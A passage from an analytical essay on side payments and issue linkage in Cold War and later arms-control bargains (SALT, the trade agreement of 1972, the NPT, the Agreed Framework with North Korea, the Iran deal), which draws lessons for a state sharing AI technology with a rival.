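Under the submarine ceilings, a country could add submarine launchers above its starting level only by dismantling older ones, as the commentary reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains. The totals in the last row were therefore roughly what each side could keep. The Soviet Union had 648 (38 per cent) more launchers than the United States, and the United States had agreed to leave that gap in place for five years.

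### What offset the higher Soviet numbers

The freeze covered launchers and left out most of the weapons in which the United States was ahead. The United States had about three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union. American aircraft in Europe and Asia could reach Soviet territory, and American submarines used bases in Scotland, Spain and Guam, close to their patrol areas. The Soviet Union had no equivalent bases near the United States. Soviet negotiators said in a formal statement that even their higher submarine ceiling only partly made up for this geographic disadvantage. The Americans rejected this reasoning but accepted the ceiling, which suggests that two governments can agree on unequal limits without agreeing on why they are unequal.

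The numbers were also easier to accept because the United States had no plan to add launchers during the five years of the freeze, while the Soviet Union was building them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, could argue that the freeze had stopped the gap from widening without requiring the United States to give up any programme.

The largest offset was the American lead in multiple warheads, which let one missile strike several separate targets. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, puts this lead at five years and notes that SALT did not restrict the weapons. Both governments had proposed restrictions in 1970. The American proposal banned testing and deployment and required on-site inspections, which Moscow was certain to refuse. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but allowed tests. The Americans had already done much of their testing, so a test ban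 would have legally barred Soviet engineers from gaining the same knowledge, while the Soviet proposal would have let them catch up. Neither side accepted the other's terms, and the United States kept fitting the warheads to its missiles.

This offset did not last. The freeze limited the number of Soviet missiles much more tightly than their power. *The Aftermath of SALT*, an article on the agreement and its reception, warned that the Soviet Union could replace its 313 heaviest missiles with a new model carrying nearly twice the payload. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was also deploying multiple warheads, and a larger missile can carry more of them. The United States had accepted fewer launchers partly because it had better technology, but the Soviet Union now had that technology as well as more launchers.

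A temporary lead can balance a concession only if the concession ends when the lead does. The Interim Agreement came fairly close to meeting this condition, since it was due to expire after five years, but both governments kept observing its limits after 1977. Anyone who defends a transfer of AI because the sharer's next model will be better is also relying on a temporary lead, and should want the transfer to be easy to stop.

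### The Senate demands equal numbers

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but the Interim Agreement met more opposition. Its main opponent was Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state who distrusted détente. His allies objected to the American approach to negotiation as well as to the missile numbers. At a Senate hearing, William Van Cleave told Jackson that, compared with the Soviet Union, the United States had a "politically naive approach" to negotiation and arms control.

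Jackson proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. It included a request that the president seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on intercontinental forces for the United States than for the Soviet Union. *The Aftermath of SALT* reports that it also included a warning that failure to reach a permanent agreement within five years could jeopardise US supreme interests. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35, after more than a month of delay.

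The word "intercontinental" excluded the American aircraft in Europe and Asia, which had helped make the unequal ceilings tolerable to the negotiators. Jackson could make his case by citing the two ceilings, while officials had to explain how bombers, bases and warheads balanced a gap of 648 launchers. A government that accepts an offset in a different form from its loss risks this kind of attack whenever a legislature has to approve the deal, because the loss is usually easier to count than the offset.

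American negotiators afterwards had to secure equal limits for both sides. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. Moscow dropped its demand to count the American forward bases. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept equal ceilings and cited "the principle of equality and equal security" as its guide (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

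In a television broadcast, *The United States and SALT* (1979), supporters said that the treaty ended a Soviet numerical advantage, while opponents said that it only appeared equal and failed Jackson's test. The Soviet Union would still have had heavy missiles with no American counterpart. Equal numbers had answered the objection of 1972, but critics could still judge the treaty by another measure.

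### Linking weapons to Vietnam, Berlin and grain

Kissinger wanted to link arms control to other issues. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* quotes him describing the SALT agreement as "linked organically, to a chain of agreements" and to a wider understanding about how the two powers should behave. This meant that Soviet help in one place should earn American concessions in another, and that Soviet misconduct should put those concessions at risk.

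The approach helped delay the start of the talks. President Lyndon Johnson had postponed them in 1968 after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Nixon waited most of another year, partly in the hope of Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. *SALT Treaties* notes that the United States successfully tested its multiple warheads during the delay, and the chance to limit them before either side had them was lost.

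The United States got little from linkage on Vietnam. The Soviet Union kept supplying North Vietnam, and may not have been able to deliver the settlement Washington wanted, because North Vietnam had its own aims and could also turn to China for arms. Linkage may still have limited the war's damage to US–Soviet relations. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour two weeks before he was due in Moscow, and Brezhnev received him anyway. By then the Soviet government stood to lose SALT, trade and a pending settlement in Germany.

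That German settlement is the best case for linking unrelated issues between rivals. In 1970 the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that accepted Europe's post-war borders. He then made their ratification depend on a satisfactory agreement about West Berlin, a city inside East Germany that the Soviet bloc had repeatedly cut off or threatened. The four occupying powers reached an agreement on access to the city in September 1971, but the Soviet Union refused to complete it until the West German parliament ratified the treaties. The Berlin agreement and the treaties came into force together on 3 June 1972, so neither side had to act first and trust the other to follow.

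Grain worked much less well as a side payment. In July 1972 the United States offered the Soviet Union $750 million in credit over three years to buy American grain. The Soviet harvest was poor, and the Soviet Union quietly bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop from one private company after another, at prices that the US government subsidised. American officials grasped the scale of the purchases too late, and American food prices rose. If the officials had known how badly the Soviet Union needed the grain, they could have asked for much more in return. They also handed it over before seeing any of the restraint it was supposed to encourage.

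The grain trade nevertheless lasted. In October 1975 the Soviet Union committed itself to buying at least six million tons a year for five years. American negotiators had also tried to obtain Soviet oil on favourable terms as part of the bargain, but got only a letter of intent. The grain purchases survived because both sides valued them for their own sake. The Soviet Union needed food, and American farmers wanted a steady customer. This also made it hard for the United States to use the sales as pressure. When the Soviet Union backed one side in Angola's civil war, Ford refused to stop the sales because the gesture would have hurt American farmers.

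### The trade agreement and the price that Congress added

On 18 October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement. The United States promised to seek "most favoured nation" status for Soviet goods, which would have given them the same low tariffs as imports from most other countries. The Soviet Union agreed to pay $722 million by 2001 to settle its debt for American supplies during the Second World War. All but $48 million of this depended on the United States granting the tariff status, which required a vote in Congress.

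Two months earlier, the Soviet government had imposed a heavy emigration tax on educated citizens, and it fell mainly on Jews. Jackson and Charles Vanik, a congressman from Ohio, responded with an amendment that would deny the tariff status and government credits to Communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union had already agreed to terms for its trade benefits, and Jackson and Vanik were now asking for another concession without offering anything more in return.

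At first it looked as though Moscow might make concessions on emigration. It stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and Jewish emigration rose from about 400 in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973. Kissinger had raised the issue privately, and Soviet leaders seem to have been willing to accept a quiet increase, but Jackson wanted a public commitment. In October 1974 he and Kissinger exchanged letters about Soviet assurances, and Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 emigrants a year. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote to Kissinger rejecting this account of what his government had promised. Kissinger kept the letter from Congress until the Soviet government published it on 18 December.

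Congress passed the trade bill with the amendment two days later. It had also reduced what the United States would give, through a measure sponsored by Senator Adlai Stevenson III that capped new lending to the Soviet Union by the government's Export-Import Bank at $300 million over four years. Credit was probably worth more to the Soviet Union than the tariff status, because it sold the United States mostly raw materials, on which tariffs were already low.

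In January 1975 the Soviet government told Washington that it would not bring the agreement into force. Doing so would by then have meant making a humiliating public concession on emigration, which Congress would regularly review, in return for much less than it had negotiated in 1972. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 that year. The Soviet Union paid its $48 million and withheld the rest.

Paying in instalments at least limited both sides' losses. The United States had not granted the tariff status, so the Soviet Union kept most of its money. A bargain in which the sharer had already handed over model weights would have ended much worse. The US executive had promised something it could not deliver alone, and the Soviet Union learned this only after it had begun to make concessions.

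The amendment's defenders cared about people whom the Soviet government would not let leave, and they thought trade was one of the few things that government wanted enough to make concessions for. Emigration did rise while the vote was pending. But once the amendment was law, Moscow had less to gain by letting people go, and it could not accept the terms without appearing to take orders from the US Senate.

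### What larger samples add

Détente offers only a handful of bargains to study, and the same few people negotiated most of them. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses a larger sample, drawn from European talks about military alliances. Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed negotiations, which earlier research had mostly ignored, and added them to a database of completed treaties. He then matched talks that included an offer of trade concessions with otherwise similar talks that did not.

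Poast found in his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, that a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. Historians may be less likely to record an offer when talks failed. When Poast allowed for such missing offers, the largest effect consistent with his data fell to 23 points.

His data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 succeeded, but only 12 included a trade offer and another 8 an offer of aid. For 1815 to 1859, before free-trade treaties became common, he found that trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, but he urged caution because there were so few cases. The finding suggests that an offer helps only when the other side wants it. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since governments might add trade terms mainly when they already expect to agree.

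Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, asked whether linkage also helps states keep their promises. He studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and whose allies are often tempted to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions, and their allies broke the terms less often. Poast reasoned that if linkage works in such hard cases, it should work almost anywhere.

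This is hard to extend to a bargain between rivals. Prospective allies, like the states in Grieco's examples, put little weight on the gap between them. A state sharing AI with a rival would be using the concession to offset a danger that the deal itself created, and none of Poast's negotiations tests that.

Heather Elko McKibben's *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies* (2008) argues that states bargain more cooperatively when each cares most about a different issue, even if they disagree on all of them. If one government cares most about missiles and the other about missile defences, each can say so honestly and expect to trade, but if both care most about missiles, each has a reason to hide how much it would concede. McKibben found support for this in European Union bargaining. SALT fits the pattern well, since Moscow wanted to limit defences and Washington wanted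 to stop the growth in Soviet launchers.

McKibben and Western (2014), in *Levels of Linkage*, compared trades within a single EU agreement with trades across separate agreements, using 70 legislative proposals and 146 interviews with national representatives. A proposal was about 2.5 times as likely to pass without a vote against it when governments had a good deal of room to trade within it as when they had little. The opportunity to trade across proposals had no clear effect. Most interviewees called such trades rare, and some said governments used them mainly to block proposals.

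Their explanation is that governments vote on separate agreements at separate times, so a state that has what it wanted from the first can break its promise on the second. Different ministries also handle the agreements, and an agriculture minister has little reason to accept a loss so that a colleague can gain elsewhere. Something similar happened to détente in the Senate, which approved the missile limits in 1972 and was then free to reopen the terms of trade two years later. The Berlin bargain avoided this problem because the governments had arranged for both halves to take effect on the same day.

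EU governments are close partners and subject to common courts, so a trade that works among them could still fail between rivals. The negative finding may apply better to rivals, because if promises across separate agreements are unreliable even among EU governments, rivals should expect them to be even less reliable.

McKibben (2013) argues in *The Effects of Structures and Power on State Bargaining Strategies* that the structure of a negotiation explains the behaviour of EU governments better than their power does. An LSE post on the research reports that a state was unlikely to give way when it had a better alternative to an agreement than its opponent did.

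### Offers that suggest weakness

Only 20 of Poast's 308 negotiations included an economic offer, which is odd if linkage can make both sides better off. James Morrow suggested a reason in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining* (1992). In a crisis, neither side knows how determined the other is. A government that offers a concession on a second issue reveals that it would rather give ground there than fight over the first. Its opponent may conclude that more pressure would bring a better offer, so governments hold back from proposing trades that both sides would have accepted.

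In the worked example above, with the weight on the gap at 0.5, a recipient that expects to gain 10 from sharing will offer side payments worth up to 7, and one that expects to gain 14 will offer up to 10. Suppose the sharer does not know which it faces, and the recipient opens with a generous package of 5. The sharer needs only 1 or 2, so 5 would satisfy it. But it takes the generous offer as a sign that the recipient's gain is 14, and asks for 9. If the true gain is 10, the talks fail, although almost any side payment between 1 and 7 would have suited both sides. A recipient that foresees this will open low or say nothing.

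Private assurances do not easily solve the problem, because rivals negotiating over a relative loss have badly aligned interests almost by definition. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024), which examines how adversaries signal across several issues, traces this literature to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. They showed that talk alone can convey more precise information when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned.

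Morrow was writing about crises, in which each side may be hours from war, but a negotiation over technology would give governments more time to test each other. A third country proposing the package, or several issues being on the agenda from the start, might help because neither government would have to be the one that asks. The SALT deadlock ended similarly, when both sides jointly announced a commitment to discuss defences and missiles together.

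### Paying opponents at home

Jackson could upset two bargains because the people who objected to them did not gain from them. Frederick Mayer argued in *Managing Domestic Differences in International Negotiations* (1992) that an agreement can be good for a country as a whole and still fail if it harms a faction with the power to block it. The government may then have to make a side payment at home.

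To win support for SALT from the Defense Department and sceptical senators, the Nixon administration promised in 1972 to press ahead with new weapons, including a bomber and a missile submarine. This partly undid the purpose of the agreement, because the new weapons alarmed Moscow. Like many deferred promises, this one was also not fully kept. In *The United States and SALT*, a critic complained in 1979 that every programme promised in order to get SALT I had since been cancelled, delayed or stretched out. Senators who felt cheated over the first agreement had less reason to accept assurances about the next.

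H. Richard Friman's *Side-Payments versus Security Cards* (1993) compares paying opponents of an economic agreement with presenting the agreement as a matter of national security. Payment suits cases where the losers are few and well organised and money can cover their losses, such as a textile industry facing imports. It costs the government something and encourages other groups to ask for the same. An appeal to security is cheaper, but the government has to be believed. American governments of the 1950s, for example, could tell textile producers that accepting Japanese goods would keep Japan on the Western side in the Cold War.

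That argument is much harder to make when the other party to the deal is the rival. Jackson's supporters could more easily say that the nation's safety was at stake than Nixon's could. A government proposing to share AI with a rival would face the same difficulty. It could pay the companies that stood to lose sales or secrets, but a senator who believed the deal endangered the country would be hard to compensate with money. The government would have to show that sharing reduced some danger. Terms the public could count and check would probably help more than a valuable concession on an unrelated issue.

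## Nuclear technology in return for restraint

A state can also offer restraint in return for technology, by promising not to put the technology to its most dangerous use and letting inspectors check. Most trade in civilian nuclear technology has followed these terms since about 1970. Restraint is good compensation for losing ground to a rival because it removes the part of the rival's gain that the sharer fears most. But it does little for the sharer if the rival breaks the promise.

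The worked example above shows how reliable the recipient's promise has to be. Without a payment, the sharer gained 2 and the recipient gained 10. The sharer put a weight of 0.5 on the gap, so its score was −2 and it refused. If 6 of the recipient's 10 came from military uses and the recipient gave those up, it would gain only 4. The sharer's score would rise to 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the deal would need no other payment. If the recipient took the technology and broke its promise, the sharer's score would be −2 again. If p is the chance that the recipient keeps its promise, the sharer's expected score is p − 2(1 − p), which reaches zero when p is two-thirds. Inspection that raised p from one-half to four-fifths would lift the score from −0.5 to 0.4, which could be enough for the sharer to accept the deal.

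### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967. Three of its articles contain the bargain with everyone else (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

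Under Article II, the other members promise not to make, acquire or seek help in making nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors account for the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes to check that none of it goes into weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

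Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars members from providing nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. A recipient that wants to avoid inspection therefore cannot turn to another member with lower standards. A state sharing AI would want the same arrangement, since a rival will not accept inspections in return for something that a third country sells without them.

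The recipients' promises are much more precise than the suppliers'. Article II is a flat ban, while Article IV asks for co-operation from members "in a position to do so" and gives no quantities, dates or prices. A country that receives little help would find it hard to prove that anyone had broken a promise. Article VI, in which all members promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, has no deadline either.

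Any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty does not require it to return the technology it has received, so a country could learn under safeguards and leave when it was ready to build weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely but kept this right to withdraw.

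Besides technology, members that gave up nuclear weapons got their neighbours' promise to do the same, which for many was probably worth more than a research reactor. A bargain between two AI powers would not offer this benefit, because the state sharing AI would not normally give up its own systems.

### Whether civilian help spread nuclear weapons

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the example for a model of AI bargains. They point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. Their count leaves out South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them around the time it joined the treaty in 1991. Even with South Africa included, the total is far below what many people expected in the early 1960s, when President Kennedy warned of a vast increase within a decade.

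Nine of the 40 countries that could have built nuclear weapons did so, but that does not measure what the treaty achieved. Five of the nine are the countries it allows to have nuclear weapons, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. The count also does not show how many of the roughly 30 other countries wanted weapons.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear co-operation, signed between 1950 and 2000, to compare countries that received peaceful nuclear help with those that did not. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He argues that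 civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and quicker, which matters most to a government that has just found a reason to want one.

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its promise to the suppliers was vague enough to allow this argument. A promise to use an AI model only for "civilian purposes" would be at least as vague.

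In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the treaty because the agency that carries out the inspections also delivers part of the aid promised in return for restraint.

Other studies are more favourable. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), agreed that civilian programmes add technical skill, but found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not pursued weapons at a significantly higher rate than other countries. He argued that a civilian programme attracts attention, which makes a secret military one easier to detect, and that a country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions.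 A later study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries with little interest in weapons were more likely to join.

These results are compatible, because civilian help could make weapons easier to build while membership makes a government less likely to try. The balance could differ between countries. But all of the studies cover governments that chose for themselves whether to seek help or become members. A government that wants a bomb may ask for civilian help as a first step, in which case the help did not create the ambition. Suppliers also choose whom to help, and may avoid countries that look dangerous, which would make the help seem safer than it is.

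Alliances are the largest complication in judging whether nuclear technology led to restraint. West Germany and Japan both received advanced nuclear technology and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both were under American protection. They may have gone without the bomb because of the technology they received, the inspections they accepted or the American weapons that already defended them. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, then gave it up and ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. Washington could threaten both South Korea's purchases of reactors and the alliance that protected it from the North. Statistical adjustment is unlikely to separate the effects of those threats cleanly, since the same government was making both.

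The sharer cannot give a rival this kind of protection. If alliances account for much of the treaty's success, trading technology for restraint would work less well between the United States and China than the treaty's record suggests.

Stafford and Trager credit civilian nuclear assistance with helping persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent them to Russia by 1996. In return it received fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its assurance in 2014, long after Ukraine had lost any nuclear leverage. The fuel was therefore the more dependable part of the payment, perhaps because Russia could deliver it while the warheads were still leaving.

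### The freeze in North Korea

The Agreed Framework of 1994 is the closest precedent for sharing AI with a rival, because it promised nuclear technology to North Korea, an adversary of the United States. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not sign a safeguards agreement until 1992. The IAEA soon found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than the 80 grams it had disclosed. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

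In May 1994 North Korean technicians removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the working reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for four to six bombs, and North Korea would not let the IAEA inspect them. The United States was seeking UN sanctions when the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, offered former US president Jimmy Carter a freeze on the country's nuclear program. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October.

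North Korea agreed to shut down its working 5-megawatt reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. It also agreed to stop building two larger reactors, which together could have produced enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern light-water reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts. Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but they are harder to misuse. They need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import. Operators also have to shut them down to remove the fuel, and inspectors can easily notice a shutdown.

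| Stage | What North Korea receives | What North Korea gives |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 150,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and some easing of the US embargo | A freeze at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring, with the fuel rods in storage |
| Each year until the first reactor works | 500,000 tonnes of oil, while construction goes ahead | Continuation of the freeze |
| A significant part of the reactor project is complete | Nothing further until inspection is complete | Full compliance with IAEA safeguards, including checks on its past plutonium production |
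| After full compliance | The key nuclear components | Dismantling of the old plants, starting when the first new reactor is installed |
| The second reactor is complete | The remaining generating capacity | Completion of the dismantling |

The United States would not hand over the key nuclear components until inspectors had established what nuclear work North Korea had done in the past. North Korea would keep its old plants until it had a new reactor. So neither country had to give up its main asset in return for only a promise. The American negotiators had first wanted the fuel rods sent to a third country, but they settled for storage in North Korea, which made the deal easier for North Korea to accept but also much easier to abandon.

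Heavy fuel oil was also a sensible choice. North Korea could burn it in power stations but could extract very little petrol or diesel from it, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Technicians installed meters at the seven plants that used the oil, but power cuts interrupted the metering, and nobody monitored the oil in storage or in transit. The State Department acknowledged evidence that perhaps 5 per cent of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses, though it saw no sign of significant diversion. The sharer was thus monitoring how the recipient used the oil as well as whether it kept the freeze.

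### Late oil and later reactors

The United States intended other countries to pay for most of this. In March 1995 it founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan. KEDO estimated that the reactors would cost about $5 billion, of which South Korea was to pay $3.22 billion and Japan $1 billion. Both countries were within range of North Korean missiles, so they had good reason to contribute. But sharing the cost made every payment depend on several governments and their legislatures.

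KEDO delivered the full 500,000 tonnes of oil on time in 1996, but did not complete the next year's allotment until January 1998, or the one after that until February 1999. In some months no oil arrived. In October 1996 ships brought 103,500 tonnes, more than a fifth of a year's supply, to ports that could not easily handle or store it. By May 1997 KEDO owed about $46 million to banks and oil suppliers. North Korea complained and asked for fixed delivery dates. In February 1999 KEDO gave it a provisional schedule for the first time, but warned that the timing depended on funds that legislatures had yet to approve.

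By July 1999 the oil had cost about $222 million in total, a small sum for the governments involved. The delays therefore came less from the size of the payment than from the need to find the money again each year. Because KEDO owed a quantity of oil, not a fixed sum, its cost changed with the market price, from $67 million for the 1996 allotment to $49 million for the 1998 one. For the 1999 budget, Congress also required the president to certify progress in negotiations with North Korea, including on missiles, before money could go to KEDO.

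The reactors fell much further behind. The Agreed Framework set a target of 2003 for completing them, but KEDO did not break ground until August 1997, and it then moved the estimated completion date to 2007. Workers laid the foundations in August 2002. North Korea asked for compensation for the electricity it would lose through the delay. It had also asked KEDO to modernise the country's power grid, at a cost of perhaps $750 million, but KEDO had refused.

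Each delay in building the reactors also postponed inspections, because the Agreed Framework tied the IAEA's work on North Korea's past plutonium production to stages in the reactors' construction. GAO had warned of this in 1998, and the IAEA had been pressing since 1995 for an early agreement on the information it would need. The schedule protected the United States from handing over nuclear components too soon, but slow construction gave North Korea more years without full inspection. A state that shares technology and makes inspections conditional on its own deliveries should expect the inspections to come late.

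The United States was also slow to ease sanctions. The two governments had agreed to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months. In January 1995 Washington allowed telephone links, American credit cards, imports of magnesite for steelmaking and a few other exceptions. President Clinton did not order the end of most economic sanctions until June 2000, and by then the United States was offering this in return for a halt to missile tests. North Korea could reasonably feel that it was being asked for a second concession in return for relief it had already been promised. American officials had a similar complaint about the whole bargain, because North Korea had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. In January 2003 the Bush administration said it would "not provide quid pro quos" for obligations that North Korea already had.

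### Two accounts of who defaulted

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enriched uranium offers another route to a bomb, one that does not require any of the plants North Korea had frozen. President Bush said in *Statement on the North Korean Nuclear Weapons Program* (Bush, 2002) that North Korea had acknowledged the programme. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, described confusion at the time over exactly what North Korea had admitted.

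The terms of the freeze listed only the graphite reactors and related facilities. But North Korea had also agreed to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to carry out its 1991 declaration with South Korea, which prohibited enrichment. Niksch therefore considers North Korea's enrichment programme a violation. The programme appears to date from about 1995, when Pakistan reportedly agreed to exchange enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. The Clinton administration reportedly learned of it in 1998 or 1999 and continued the oil deliveries.

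The North Korean government blamed the United States. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, it argued that Washington had been obliged to provide the reactors by 2003 in return for the freeze, and had therefore lost any right to talk about how others carried out the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman on 25 October cited the delays, American sanctions and threats of pre-emptive attack. The United States had promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea, but President Bush had since named the country as part of an "axis of evil".

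North Korea had a real grievance, though 2003 was a target date and had not yet passed. Its own breach was more serious, because restraint was all that the United States was to receive in return. If the reported dates are right, the breach also began before most of the delays. North Korea might still have seen enrichment as insurance against an American default. If so, doubts about whether the United States would deliver had weakened North Korea's restraint from the beginning, though they would not excuse the breach.

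In November 2002 KEDO suspended oil shipments from December and made future ones depend on credible steps to dismantle the uranium programme. South Korea had reportedly argued against this, and it had a fair case given the estimates at the time. The CIA thought North Korea could probably make a uranium bomb in 2004, whereas the stored fuel rods could yield four to six plutonium bombs within about six months. By stopping the oil in response to the uranium programme, the United States and its partners put at risk the part of the agreement that was still containing the more immediate plutonium threat. They argued that if they kept supplying oil after such a violation, North Korea would learn that it could cheat without penalty.

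According to KEDO's chronology, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb five months later.

During the eight years of the freeze, the small reactor alone could have produced plutonium for about eight bombs, at Niksch's estimate of one a year, and the larger reactors could have produced far more if North Korea had finished them. The freeze was a good return on the cost of the oil. But North Korea never received the key nuclear components, so the case does not show whether full inspection would have been adequate compensation for them.

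As in the US–Soviet trade agreement of 1972, payment by instalments limited each country's losses when the other stopped, but it also gave each repeated opportunities to be late or attach new conditions. For AI, monitored access resembles the oil and model weights resemble the reactor components, so a sharer would have to obtain its inspections before handing over any weights.

### The limits that Iran accepted

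The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) set numerical limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main site. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabled a reactor core before the main sanctions relief began in January 2016. In return, the United States mainly suspended sanctions, which it could restore at once. President Trump restored them after withdrawing from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching to 60 per cent.

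If Iran breached the deal, any of the other participants could bring back UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Iran had no comparable remedy against the United States, apart from abandoning its own limits. Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring sanctions in August 2025, two months after Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful. In October, when the UN resolution behind the deal was due to expire, Iran declared that the restrictions no longer bound it. The limits and the sanctions relief had both been easy to count, but neither survived.

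### Payments that nobody can enforce

No court could have compelled the United States to stay in the Iran deal or KEDO to deliver oil on time. In *Side Payments in World Politics*, Kapstein (2025) asks what a "binding agreement" can mean without such enforcement. He finds that states are more likely to honour promised payments that cost them little. According to Princeton SPIA's summary, payments also tend to fail when countries can enjoy the benefits of an agreement without contributing, or when the payer or the recipient lacks credibility. Rich countries, for example, have given poorer ones billions less for climate policy than they promised.

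Kapstein suggests treating a side payment as a flow, because a country may need a continuing reason to stay in an agreement. A payment that has to continue is also more likely to be small. The Korean oil fits this description quite well. Deliveries lasted almost eight years, while the $5 billion reactors never got far beyond their foundations. This is only one case, though, and even the oil was often late.

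*Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) uses an experiment to compare binding and non-binding payments more cleanly. The experiment paired 104 students at an American university to compete for a prize of 60 points. Each player could spend points on the contest, and their chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. Neither player got back the points they spent. In theory, each player should spend 15 points, which leaves the pair with 30 of the 60.

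In some sessions one player, the proposer, could first offer the other, the responder, a side payment to stay out of the contest. If the offer was binding, a responder who accepted it gave up the prize without a contest. If it was non-binding, the responder could take the money and fight anyway. A purely self-interested responder would always do so, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer nothing. The students played 30 rounds, with a new random partner each time, and switched roles halfway through.

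| | No side payment | Non-binding offer | Binding offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted joint earnings | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Actual joint earnings | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| Pairs that avoided the contest | – | 14% | 68% |
| Average offer | – | 11.0 | 26.2 |
| Average spending by each player who fought | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

Players who had no chance to make a deal wasted nearly the whole prize. Binding offers raised the pair's earnings by about 41 points and non-binding ones by about 17. Avoiding the contest accounted for 87 per cent of the gain from binding offers, but only 39 per cent of the gain from non-binding ones. The rest of the gain from non-binding offers came from players who still fought but spent less. Proposers who offered more also tended to spend less on the contest afterwards, so an offer may have partly signalled that the proposer did not want an expensive fight.

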